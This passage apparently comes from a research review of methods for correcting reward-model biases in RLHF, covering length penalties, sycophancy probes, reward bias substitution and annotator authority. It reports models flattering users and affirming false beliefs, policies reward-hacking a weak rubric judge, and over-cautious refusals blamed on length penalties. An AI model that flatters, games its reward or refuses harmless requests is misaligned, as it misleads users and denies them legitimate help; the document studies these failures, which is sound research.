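Penalizing agreement requires a way to detect it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to recognize sycophantic answers. They subtracted a multiple of the classifier's score from the reward, choosing the multiple so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward did across answers to the same prompt.

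They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which responses were more positive. When best-of-N used the original reward, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as N increased, but with the penalty, it influenced the feedback less.

This success is compatible with the poor results on factual questions. A user's opinion of a poem shouldn't change the assessment of its quality, so the correction can remove all of this kind of agreement. On factual questions the user is often right, so some agreement has to be preserved. The experiment didn't measure whether the penalty made the feedback less useful. It also stopped at N = 32, so optimization was fairly weak, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most 2.5.

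Stronger optimization can magnify the effect of a small error in the detector. In the 60:40 example, with a penalty of 0.41 and β = 0.1, a detector might miss 10% of agreeing answers at the start of training. Those answers keep their full reward, so training multiplies their weight by 58 relative to the others. The overall rate of agreement then rises from 50% to 87%.

The answers a detector misses may also be the hardest to recognize as sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can support a belief through selective framing without stating agreement, and that optimizing against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors. A developer would therefore need to check the trained policy's answers with a different method, such as human review, rather than rely on a low score from the detector used in training.

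### Moving the outputs to a target rate

Developers can also correct the policy's outputs directly if they know how often an attribute should appear. To move its rate from p to t, they change its log-odds by

log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))

Ferrara and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DPO policy on biased labels, and it signed with women's names 96.7% of the time. Bringing this to 50% requires lowering the log-odds of a woman's name by 3.38, which multiplies the odds by 0.034. At β = 0.1, lowering the reward for women's names by 0.34 would have the same effect.

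The system can adjust the probabilities of names while it generates a signature, but to correct an attribute of the whole text, it may have to generate complete answers and reject some of them. If it corrected the names this way, it would keep only 3.4% of the answers signed by women and 100% of the rest, so it would need about 15 attempts for every answer it returned. Rejection takes far fewer attempts when the policy is only slightly biased.

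Ferrara and colleagues tested a version that changes the policy through a short extra training stage, which needs no annotators. They had a biased policy with 0.5 billion parameters answer 3,000 new prompts, then created pairs by changing only the gender or racial association of the name in each signature. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the labels favored neither name. They trained on these pairs with BA-DPO's loss, but fixed the bias term at a value b instead of estimating it. The loss is lowest when the policy's reward gap is −b, so the developer can choose b to produce the desired shift.

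The calculated value lowered the probability of women's names from 96% to only 74%, because the policy hadn't fully adjusted after 1,000 training steps. The team then used larger values, calibrated on one run. Across three runs, the probability averaged 50% for women's names and 47% for Black-coded names, down from 99% for the latter. The length and judged quality of the answers barely changed.

These figures are total probabilities over all the names in the study, but the signatures the policy generated were less balanced. In one run with nearly equal probabilities, 69% of signatures used names typical of Black women, because generation concentrated on a few likely names. Developers who use this method should therefore also count how often the attribute appears in generated outputs.

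A 50% target is easy to defend for names in this setting, but length and formatting have no obvious fair rate. Different prompts need different amounts of detail, and forcing half of all answers to use lists would make some of them worse.

### Instructions and filters

Telling a model to be concise or to challenge mistakes requires no access to its weights. To test how easily instructions could change a model's ranking, Huang and colleagues compared answers from the same models under ordinary instructions, a request for as much detail as possible and a request to be concise. Judges that favored length gave these versions different win rates.

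Instructions change the answers but not how the reward model scores them. Given several concise answers, a length-biased reward model will still tend to score the longest one highest. An instruction also doesn't guarantee how often a behavior will occur, so its effect has to be measured separately for each model and type of prompt.

A filter can reject unwanted answers before a user sees them, but it can only choose from what the policy produces. Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief 98% of the time, and a filter rejects 90% of the agreeing answers and none of the corrections. About 83% of the answers that pass will still agree, because the policy produces so few corrections. If the policy agreed only half the time, about 9% of the answers that passed the same filter would agree.

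### Controlling for length and style in leaderboards

Leaderboards can correct for a bias without changing any model. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Its second version reports a length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, has a similar length-adjusted ranking.

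A leaderboard can correct for answer length by adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, or log-odds of 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the regression attributes 0.5 to that difference, the adjusted log-odds are about −0.09. A would then win 48% of comparisons between answers of equal length, so B would rank higher. The leaderboard can also add a term for formatting, based on the number of headings, lists and bold phrases.

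Huang and colleagues also calibrated open reward models and used them to rank the 184 models on AlpacaEval. One of these rankings had a correlation of 0.975 with AlpacaEval 2 and 0.951 with Chatbot Arena's ranking at the time. A fairly small reward model, once calibrated, could therefore reproduce much of an expensive evaluation, at least for the models of 2024.

An adjustment that gives good agreement on a ranking may not work for choosing individual answers. Fein and colleagues note that AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length across many examples, although the effect can vary between prompts. The adjustment also treats the whole estimated effect of length as irrelevant, including any that comes from useful detail in longer answers. Length-controlled rankings can discourage developers from lengthening answers to win votes, but they don't shorten the answers the models give.

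### When is a cheap, reversible correction enough?

A developer can undo a correction more easily when it is applied at inference than when it is used in training. If the corrected reward only selects among finished answers, as in best-of-N sampling, the developer can keep the original scores and switch the correction off for the next request. If the corrected reward trains a policy, any mistake in the correction affects the policy's weights, and undoing it requires an earlier copy of the model or another training run. It makes sense to test a new correction with best-of-N first, although a small N may not show how the correction behaves under strong optimization.

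The best option also depends on what the developer can access. Calibration needs only the reward model's scores and a measurable attribute, so it can work even when the training data are private. Removing directions or features requires the reward model's activations, and Papadatos and Freedman note that these are unavailable for many leading systems. Instructions and filters work even when the developer can see only the finished answers.

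Correcting the outputs is especially useful when applications need different behavior. A medical reference tool and a tutor for beginners could use the same policy with different limits on length. Building one of those limits into the reward would impose it on both.

These methods are less suitable when other people will use the policy without the correction. Someone who downloads an open model's weights can omit its filter or instructions, and will then get the original bias. A developer who plans to release the weights needs to correct the policy itself first.

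## When does a correction overshoot or create another bias, and how would anyone know?

A length correction that is too strong can replace a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. Even a correction of the right size can lead to another bias, because training may push the policy toward a different attribute, such as a confident tone. Tests that score a fixed set of answers can miss both problems, so a developer has to examine what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward.

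### Reward models that now penalize length

The developers of several recent reward models curated their training data to remove length bias. Fein and colleagues checked for the opposite bias with the math test described in the previous section. They used grade-school math because a solution can be made longer without making its answer wrong. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tried to solve each problem 100 times. The team picked one correct and one incorrect solution, then had the same model write a longer version of the correct one.

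All four of the newer reward models ranked the correct solution first less often when it was long. Their preference for shorter solutions led them to rank wrong answers first, though it would be reasonable for choosing between two correct solutions.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curation. That is plausible, but they didn't test versions of the same models trained on uncurated data, and the rewriting may have made the solutions worse in other ways.

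The direction of the bias also depends on the test. The Skywork Llama model penalized long math solutions, yet on RM-Bench it was more accurate when the right answer had the richer style. In tests for *Reward Bias Substitution*, its rewards correlated with length at +0.13 among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, but at only +0.02 among ordinary solutions to the same math problem. A developer who saw only the penalty on long math solutions might add a bonus for length, which would probably make the bias on general prompts worse.

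Removing the influence of length can also show that a reward model has learned little else. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training pairs by length, which changed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), as summarized in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that two common length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Its alternative lets the reward for length vary by prompt. A policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 28%, while one trained after length balancing won 25% and lost 45%. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that a correction can overshoot less by leaving part of the length preference in place.

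### A length penalty that was too strong

R-DPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, charges the policy a fixed penalty α for every token. Its loss is

−log σ(Δ + α · (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer))

This has the same form as BA-DPO's loss, except that the developer fixes the size of the bias in advance. The published setting of α = 0.02 corresponds to a bias of 4.0 in log-odds for two answers that differ by 200 tokens. In MultiPref, annotators' entire preference for clearly longer answers was only about 1.0.

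Ferrara and colleagues therefore used a weaker setting, α = 0.005, for their main comparison. At that setting, R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO had added to the smaller model's answers and 89% for the larger model. BA-DPO removed about half, so R-DPO was the better correction if only token counts are considered.

Ferrara and colleagues conclude from their test for remaining bias that R-DPO had reversed the length bias. The test uses the held-out gap, which is a policy's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices on new pairs that differ greatly in length, minus its accuracy on other new pairs. This gap was clearly positive for both models after DPO, but about −4 percentage points for both after R-DPO.

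At the published setting, answers shrank to an average of 138 tokens, less than half their length before preference training. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 57 to 62% after DPO. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as training pressure shifting from length to formatting, which annotators favored about as strongly as length.

This is limited evidence for such a shift. The Markdown figure gives more weight to answers of the lengths that were common before preference training, so it depends heavily on the few long answers when most are very short. Markdown use at the weaker setting was about the same as after DPO, so the shift appeared only in a policy that the penalty had already badly damaged.

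### Why pressure can move to another attribute

*Reward Bias Substitution* names this kind of shift, which can occur because attributes overlap. For example, hedging takes words, so shorter answers often sound more confident, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

Suppose a reference policy writes long, hedged answers half the time and short, confident answers the other half. The answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.4 for length and 0.4 for confidence. The bonuses cancel, so training leaves the policy unchanged. If the developer removes the length bonus, confident answers have an advantage of 0.4, and training at β = 0.1 produces a policy that gives them 98% of the time. The length correction was the right size, but the length bias had been offsetting the confidence bias.

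Similarly, researchers have found that stopping an image classifier from relying on one misleading cue can make it rely more on another.

*Reward Bias Substitution* looked for other overlaps in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, but the paper found no reliable link between sycophancy and length when it used the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts to identify sycophancy.

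### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The same team tested for substitution in full training runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback prompts, using the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama model as the reward model. For every 100 tokens in an answer, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its reward. They trained with four random seeds at each penalty level, for 600 steps per run at β = 0.02. The training algorithm, GRPO, generated four answers to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

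| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
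| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points. Stated confidence rose slightly and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall, so a developer who checked only those questions would have missed the damage. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

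It is less clear that optimization shifted to confidence. The difference between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 points of that 19-point increase came from lower accuracy. The team didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change, or whether the models refused more questions. The penalty may have removed something useful from the answers, which would be overcorrection.

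The larger penalty was also stronger than necessary. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps because the team capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The smaller penalty brought the length back to about where it began, and the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The harm was clear only when the penalty made answers much shorter than they were before training.

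The experiment therefore shows that a strong length penalty can damage abilities a developer isn't measuring. It is weaker evidence that a penalty of the right size would do the same, and it covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports a related failure in three other language models trained with a similar penalty. The quality of the models' answers still declined late in training, which the researchers blamed on overly cautious refusals. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, however, the researchers did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

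### Sorting the outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. The category depends on whether true quality improved and whether any unwanted attribute other than the one the developer targeted changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted attribute changed | Another unwanted attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
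| Improved | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Got worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction that makes answers better overall but introduces a new bias is easy to mistake for a full success. If the developer starts the next round of training from the resulting policy, the new bias carries over.

Whether a correction helps or does harm can also depend on the data it is based on. People and AI judges don't favor length equally, so a length correction based on human votes may help while one based on an AI judge's votes does harm.

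One weakness of this scheme is that it counts any change in another attribute, even an improvement. Suppose the reward model in the earlier example had a bonus for length but none for confidence. Ordinary training would then reduce confident answers from 50% to 2%, because the long answers were the hedged ones. Removing the length bonus would bring confident answers back to 50%, and the scheme would count that recovery as a shift toward confidence. A developer can avoid this mistake by also comparing the corrected policy with the reference policy.

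### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench test reward models on sets of answers collected in advance. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses one corrected reward and four reference policies. Suppose every answer has a length, a level of confidence and a level of accuracy, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Only accuracy matters, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. The correction subtracts length. The three attributes are unrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect there, removing the effect of length and leaving the effects of confidence and accuracy unchanged.

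The four reference policies differ in how these attributes go together in their answers. If the attributes follow a normal distribution, the correction changes the trained policy's average for another attribute by

−(correlation between length and that attribute) / β

The table shows the results for β = 1, in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
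|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set is the same in every row, so any score based on it is also the same across rows. Such a score measures how the reward model rates the answers in that set, but not which answers a particular policy will write.

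In the paper's version of this example, the correlation in the second and third rows is positive, so the second unwanted attribute falls instead of rising. Either change counts under the classification, and the proof works with both.

A second theorem is that measuring the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classification depends only on how true quality and the unwanted attributes differ between the two policies. The developer still needs a way to measure true quality and a list of unwanted attributes, and preference votes don't provide either. A developer who tests only three attributes can rule out a shift among those three but could miss a shift to a fourth.

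### The same problem in two published corrections

The team also retested two length corrections from the previous section, using each corrected reward to pick the best of 64 answers. As described there, Huang and colleagues' calibration worked when answers to all prompts were pooled, but not among answers to the same prompt. The remaining bias differed by task, with the four newer reward models favoring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and all five favoring longer ones on math problems.

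Answers selected using the calibrated rewards won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against answers selected using the original rewards, depending on the reward model. Math accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for the Allen Institute's model. Removing the length direction, the method of Fein and colleagues, gave win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% for four reward models but only 46.2% for the Allen model. Most of these differences are small, but the overall correlation with length did not predict which reward models would do worse.

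### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem assumes that the reward adds up attributes and that answers follow a normal distribution, mostly to keep the mathematics simple. One example is enough to prove that fixed tests can fail, and the paper also works through a case with a curved reward.

But one example doesn't show how often such tests mislead developers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing which reward models to test further, but it can't replace testing the policy.

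The theorem also keeps the test set fixed while the reference policy changes. A developer who knows the reference policy can estimate how the trained policy will behave by building a test set from the reference policy's answers and weighting each one in proportion to exp(r/β). *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges this exception. The weighting works when optimization is weak. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the trained policy's average reward is 1/β higher than the reference policy's. At β = 1, many of the reference policy's answers score that high. At β = 0.1, the trained policy's average is ten standard deviations higher, and no realistic test set would contain an answer with that score.

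Deciding when another attribute has changed is harder. Almost any correction changes every attribute a little, so the paper ignores differences that could be due to sampling error. With enough data, though, even trivial changes will be statistically significant, and nearly every successful correction will seem to have changed something else. Checking many attributes also produces false alarms. If a developer tests ten independent attributes at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Deciding beforehand how large a change would matter avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

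### What have published methods measured?

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 papers on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough to show that a method had succeeded without creating another bias.

- In five papers, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the team's own retest of the calibration and direction-removal methods.
- Twelve papers reported better answers from the corrected policy, but did not check a full list of other unwanted attributes.
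- The other thirteen did not measure the effect of the correction itself on the quality of a policy's answers.

Some of the 30 methods may still have worked despite these results, because the standard is demanding and most of the papers came out before anyone had proposed it. A few papers tracked another attribute, and in one of them refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Many of the papers targeted length. Hedging makes answers longer, so correcting for length could discourage it, but no paper measured whether the corrected policy had become more confident.

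### How can a developer check a correction?

The most direct check is to optimize against the original and corrected rewards separately, then compare the resulting answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two reference policies from different model families. It suggests tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with a measure of correctness.

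The comparison should allow for changes in the scale of the reward. If a correction halves all reward gaps, training behaves as if β had doubled. At β = 0.1, a 60:40 preference for some other attribute would then raise that attribute's rate from 50% to 88% instead of 98%. The correction would seem to have reduced a second bias when it had only weakened training. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy makes this mistake less likely.

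Developers can also test the correction at several strengths. If half the correction improves true quality but the full correction reduces it, the full correction is too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the correction is probably removing something useful. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, neither penalty level improved accuracy on open questions, which suggests that the penalty was removing something useful. However, the experiment tested only two levels, so a smaller penalty might still help.

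When a question has a known answer, a developer can change an attribute of a response without changing whether it is correct. The test should add the attribute to right answers in some pairs and to wrong answers in others, as RM-Bench does. Otherwise a reversed bias can look like an improvement, which is why patterning's loss on the Easy split mattered. Success on math problems may not carry over to open-ended advice.

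The held-out gap uses ordinary preference labels, so it works even when nobody knows the right answers. Ferrara and colleagues aim for a gap near zero, but an unbiased reward can have a negative gap. Suppose a reward captures quality perfectly and ignores length, and one answer in every pair is better by 1.0. When the answers are equally long, the reward predicts 73% of votes. Suppose annotators also have a bias of 1.0 toward longer answers. They then choose the better answer 88% of the time when it is longer and 50% when it is shorter. If these cases are equally common, the reward predicts 69% of votes on pairs that differ in length. This unbiased reward therefore has a gap of −4 points, the same as R-DPO's.

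R-DPO probably reversed the bias in the smaller model. After DPO or BA-DPO, that model predicted only about 52% of choices on pairs of similar length. If the same was true after R-DPO, it predicted about 48% on the other pairs, which is worse than guessing, and ignoring length wouldn't cause that. For a more accurate model, the same gap of −4 points could mean that the correction was about right.

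**Independent judges.** A judge that shares the bias being corrected will tend to give a successful correction a low score. Ferrara and colleagues stripped signatures and Markdown from answers before scoring them. A developer can't strip out length in the same way, but can compare answers of similar length.

Adjusting the win rate for length solves only part of the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29% when researchers changed only the length of the answers they asked for.

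The judge that evaluates a policy should also differ from whatever supplied the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy using a weak AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly counted as met early in training, and 65% by the end. A developer who relied on the weak judge to evaluate the policy would have overestimated its progress.

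### Have deployed models been overcorrected?

The clearest examples are the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. These models are public, so other teams may train policies on rewards that penalize correct long solutions. The math test didn't measure whether those policies give worse answers.

GPT-5 may be an example of overcorrection in a consumer product. OpenAI released it in August 2025, after working to reduce the sycophancy that had caused problems with GPT-4o. Some users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI then made it warmer.

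Warmth and sycophancy may be connected. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) fine-tuned five language models on warmer conversations, which made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. But it didn't test whether reducing sycophancy makes a model colder.

The complaints also don't show that the work on sycophancy was responsible. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and some users may have missed a personality they were used to. Others may have missed the flattery, in which case their complaints would suggest that the correction had worked. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to compare two versions of GPT-5 that differed only in the sycophancy correction, and measure warmth separately from agreement with false claims.

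## Who decides which preferences count as errors?

Votes can't show how much of a shared preference is a mistake, so someone has to decide how much of it the trained model should keep. Take again the example in which 73% of annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the reference policy writes both equally often, and β is 0.1. A developer could reasonably aim for any of these results:

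- 50% long answers, as before training. The developer treats the whole reward gap of 1.0 as bias and removes it.
- 73% long answers, to match the votes. The developer keeps only 0.1 of the gap, because exp(0.1/0.1) gives odds of 2.7 to 1.
- Over 99.9% long answers. The developer keeps the whole gap, and the majority gets its choice almost every time.

The second option removes nine-tenths of the gap without treating any vote as a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target a "normative decision" that the labels do not determine. The developer needs other grounds for choosing a target, such as how much users value length and why annotators' judgments should count.

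### When is a longer answer better?

Part of the preference for length is a preference for information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but contained no more information, won less than half the time, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers that covered the topic more thoroughly won more than half the time.

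The team also asked people to compare answers. The table shows how often each kind of answer beat GPT-4's ordinary one. The last column is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human judges | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

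If people overvalue length, any length correction has to move the results away from human judgments. Hu and colleagues conclude from such a move that the length correction is unreliable, but that follows only if people's preference for length was sound.

Information mass measures how much an answer contains, not how much the user needs, so it doesn't settle the question either. For one prompt about whether a tweet was offensive, the GPT-4 judge chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a shorter one. A single value for length would be wrong either for that prompt or for one that needs a full explanation.

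### Three reasons to ask annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether a developer may overrule annotators depends on why the annotators' judgments matter. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model behaves. The table lists Coyne's examples and adds what each role implies for correcting labels.

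| Annotators' role | Who should annotate | When the developer may overrule them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Whenever the developer disagrees | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | When better evidence contradicts them | Is this medication dose correct? |
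| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | When the sample or the question distorts those views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Only when they go beyond their task | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

InstructGPT's team took the first approach. As Coyne points out, they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they favored contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A developer who takes this approach can remove a preference for length simply because they dislike long answers. That makes correction easy, but people with different tastes have no reason to accept the result.

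Correction is easiest to justify when annotators judge facts, because anyone can check their labels against an outside standard. For example, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Correcting for that doesn't override anyone's wishes, since they were trying to find the errors.

When labels are evidence about a community's views, a preference for longer answers is part of what the developer wants to measure. The developer can still correct for who took part, even if no annotator made a mistake. Suppose 80% of annotators are specialists, who choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and the rest are beginners, who choose it 45% of the time. Together they choose it 73% of the time. If the model's users are half specialists and half beginners, reweighting the labels to match would lower that figure to 62.5% and the reward gap from 1.0 to 0.51.

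Correction is hardest to justify when annotators have authority, because their decision counts even if the developer thinks it is wrong. The developer could fix a label if an annotator pressed the wrong button, but subtracting a bias term would replace the annotators' decision. Coyne allows some limits on this authority. For instance, a panel that decides what is harmful must apply a reasonable meaning of "harmful".

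Few current annotators have this kind of authority. Coyne argues that it requires a representative group and a developer who agrees to follow the group's decisions, while most projects rely on crowdworkers. But a developer who claims to follow the public's judgment can't also drop annotators for disagreeing with the company. Coyne warns that if one did, responsibility for any harm would seem to pass partly to the annotators, even though the developer had kept control.

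These roles also affect which correction makes sense and can change the right target. Dawid and Skene's method scores annotators by how well they agree with one another, which suits questions with one right answer. If the question is what a community thinks, the same method would mark people with minority views as unreliable. Coyne favors using the share of votes to represent a community's views, which fits the target of 73% long answers. Majority rule, a common default for collective decisions, would make nearly every answer long.

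One vote for the "better" answer can combine several kinds of judgment. An annotator may choose an answer because it is more accurate, less offensive or closer to the company's style. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment of each quality, with annotators and instructions suited to it. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

### What if annotators had no preference to report?

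Ghafouri and colleagues question whether there is always a preference to correct. People can answer without having an opinion, and they often construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, an annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100, and that of a reworded version at 0.

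The team examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and constructed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common such labels are. The team accepts that choices between clearly better and worse answers often reflect stable preferences. Even a constructed preference can be useful. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

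### Does filtering remove errors or people?

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, and deliberately included many borderline ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority judgments in this dataset.

The effect appears smaller in their appendix. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and compared the majority judgments with those of the whole group. The result changed on 17 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Some of these changes could also be due to chance, because the samples were small and annotators disagreed on many prompts.

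The measure of inconsistency has a more serious problem. The team grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a careful annotator rates five prompts about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each one is, and does the same for every other theme. Their ratio is near 1. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 has a ratio of 0 and so looks more reliable. This could partly explain why the less consistent half gave lower harm ratings, since they may have been more willing to judge some requests on sensitive topics harmless.

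The filter therefore removes people with a more permissive view of harm, along with any errors they made. Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same data as information about how people's values differ. They found that annotators who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm ratings, although annotators' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation.

Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then give unstable answers less weight without judging their content. However, repetition can't reveal a shared bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer would pass the test.

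### Is there a true preference underneath?

Horter and colleagues, who used an AI judge to reduce the influence of labels that seemed biased, assume that people have true preferences that cognitive biases can hide. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices. They defend this by saying they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people decide quickly, but that a language model doesn't face the same limits and shouldn't copy the shortcuts unthinkingly.

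This defense is strong for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability rule out the popular answer. It is weaker for some other biases that Horter and colleagues describe, such as caring more about losses than about equal gains. An experiment can show that people choose inconsistently without showing which of their choices is right. Horter and colleagues also lacked an independent standard that covered every question in CogBias, their main dataset, so they treated the option with the lowest bias score as correct.

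Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make this objection to economists who try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned without error. In one experiment they discuss, students who were given a coffee mug stated a median selling price of $7.12. Other students, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, valued the mug at only $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first valuation is too high or the second too low.

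Infante and colleagues argue that "purifying" preferences assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. An imaginary SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. If reasoning doesn't determine which food is better overall, SuperReasoner can follow the same inclination as Joe without making a mistake. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal a fixed preference for either food.

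Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't require an inner agent. If someone cares about their health, binges on sugar and regrets it each time, we have good evidence that they would rather not binge. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The dispute is mainly about choices that can't be checked against an outside standard, as the energy choice can be checked against price. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* attributes the differences between approaches to their starting assumptions. Some approaches assume that the preferences that matter don't depend on context, while others treat consumers' own choices as decisive.

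A preference for length can resemble either kind of choice. Preferring an answer that only repeats itself is like choosing the more expensive tariff, while preferring a fuller explanation is more like choosing between cake and fruit. Imagining a perfectly rational annotator doesn't help much to tell the two apart, because someone with unlimited knowledge and attention would need no explanation and could read padding with almost no effort.

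### How could developers choose a target?

Some critics would judge answers by a standard other than annotators' preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to using preferences as a substitute for values, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes standards that fit a system's task or role. Under that proposal, a tutoring system's answer would be too long if a good tutor would have said less, even if annotators preferred it. People would still have to agree on what makes a good tutor.

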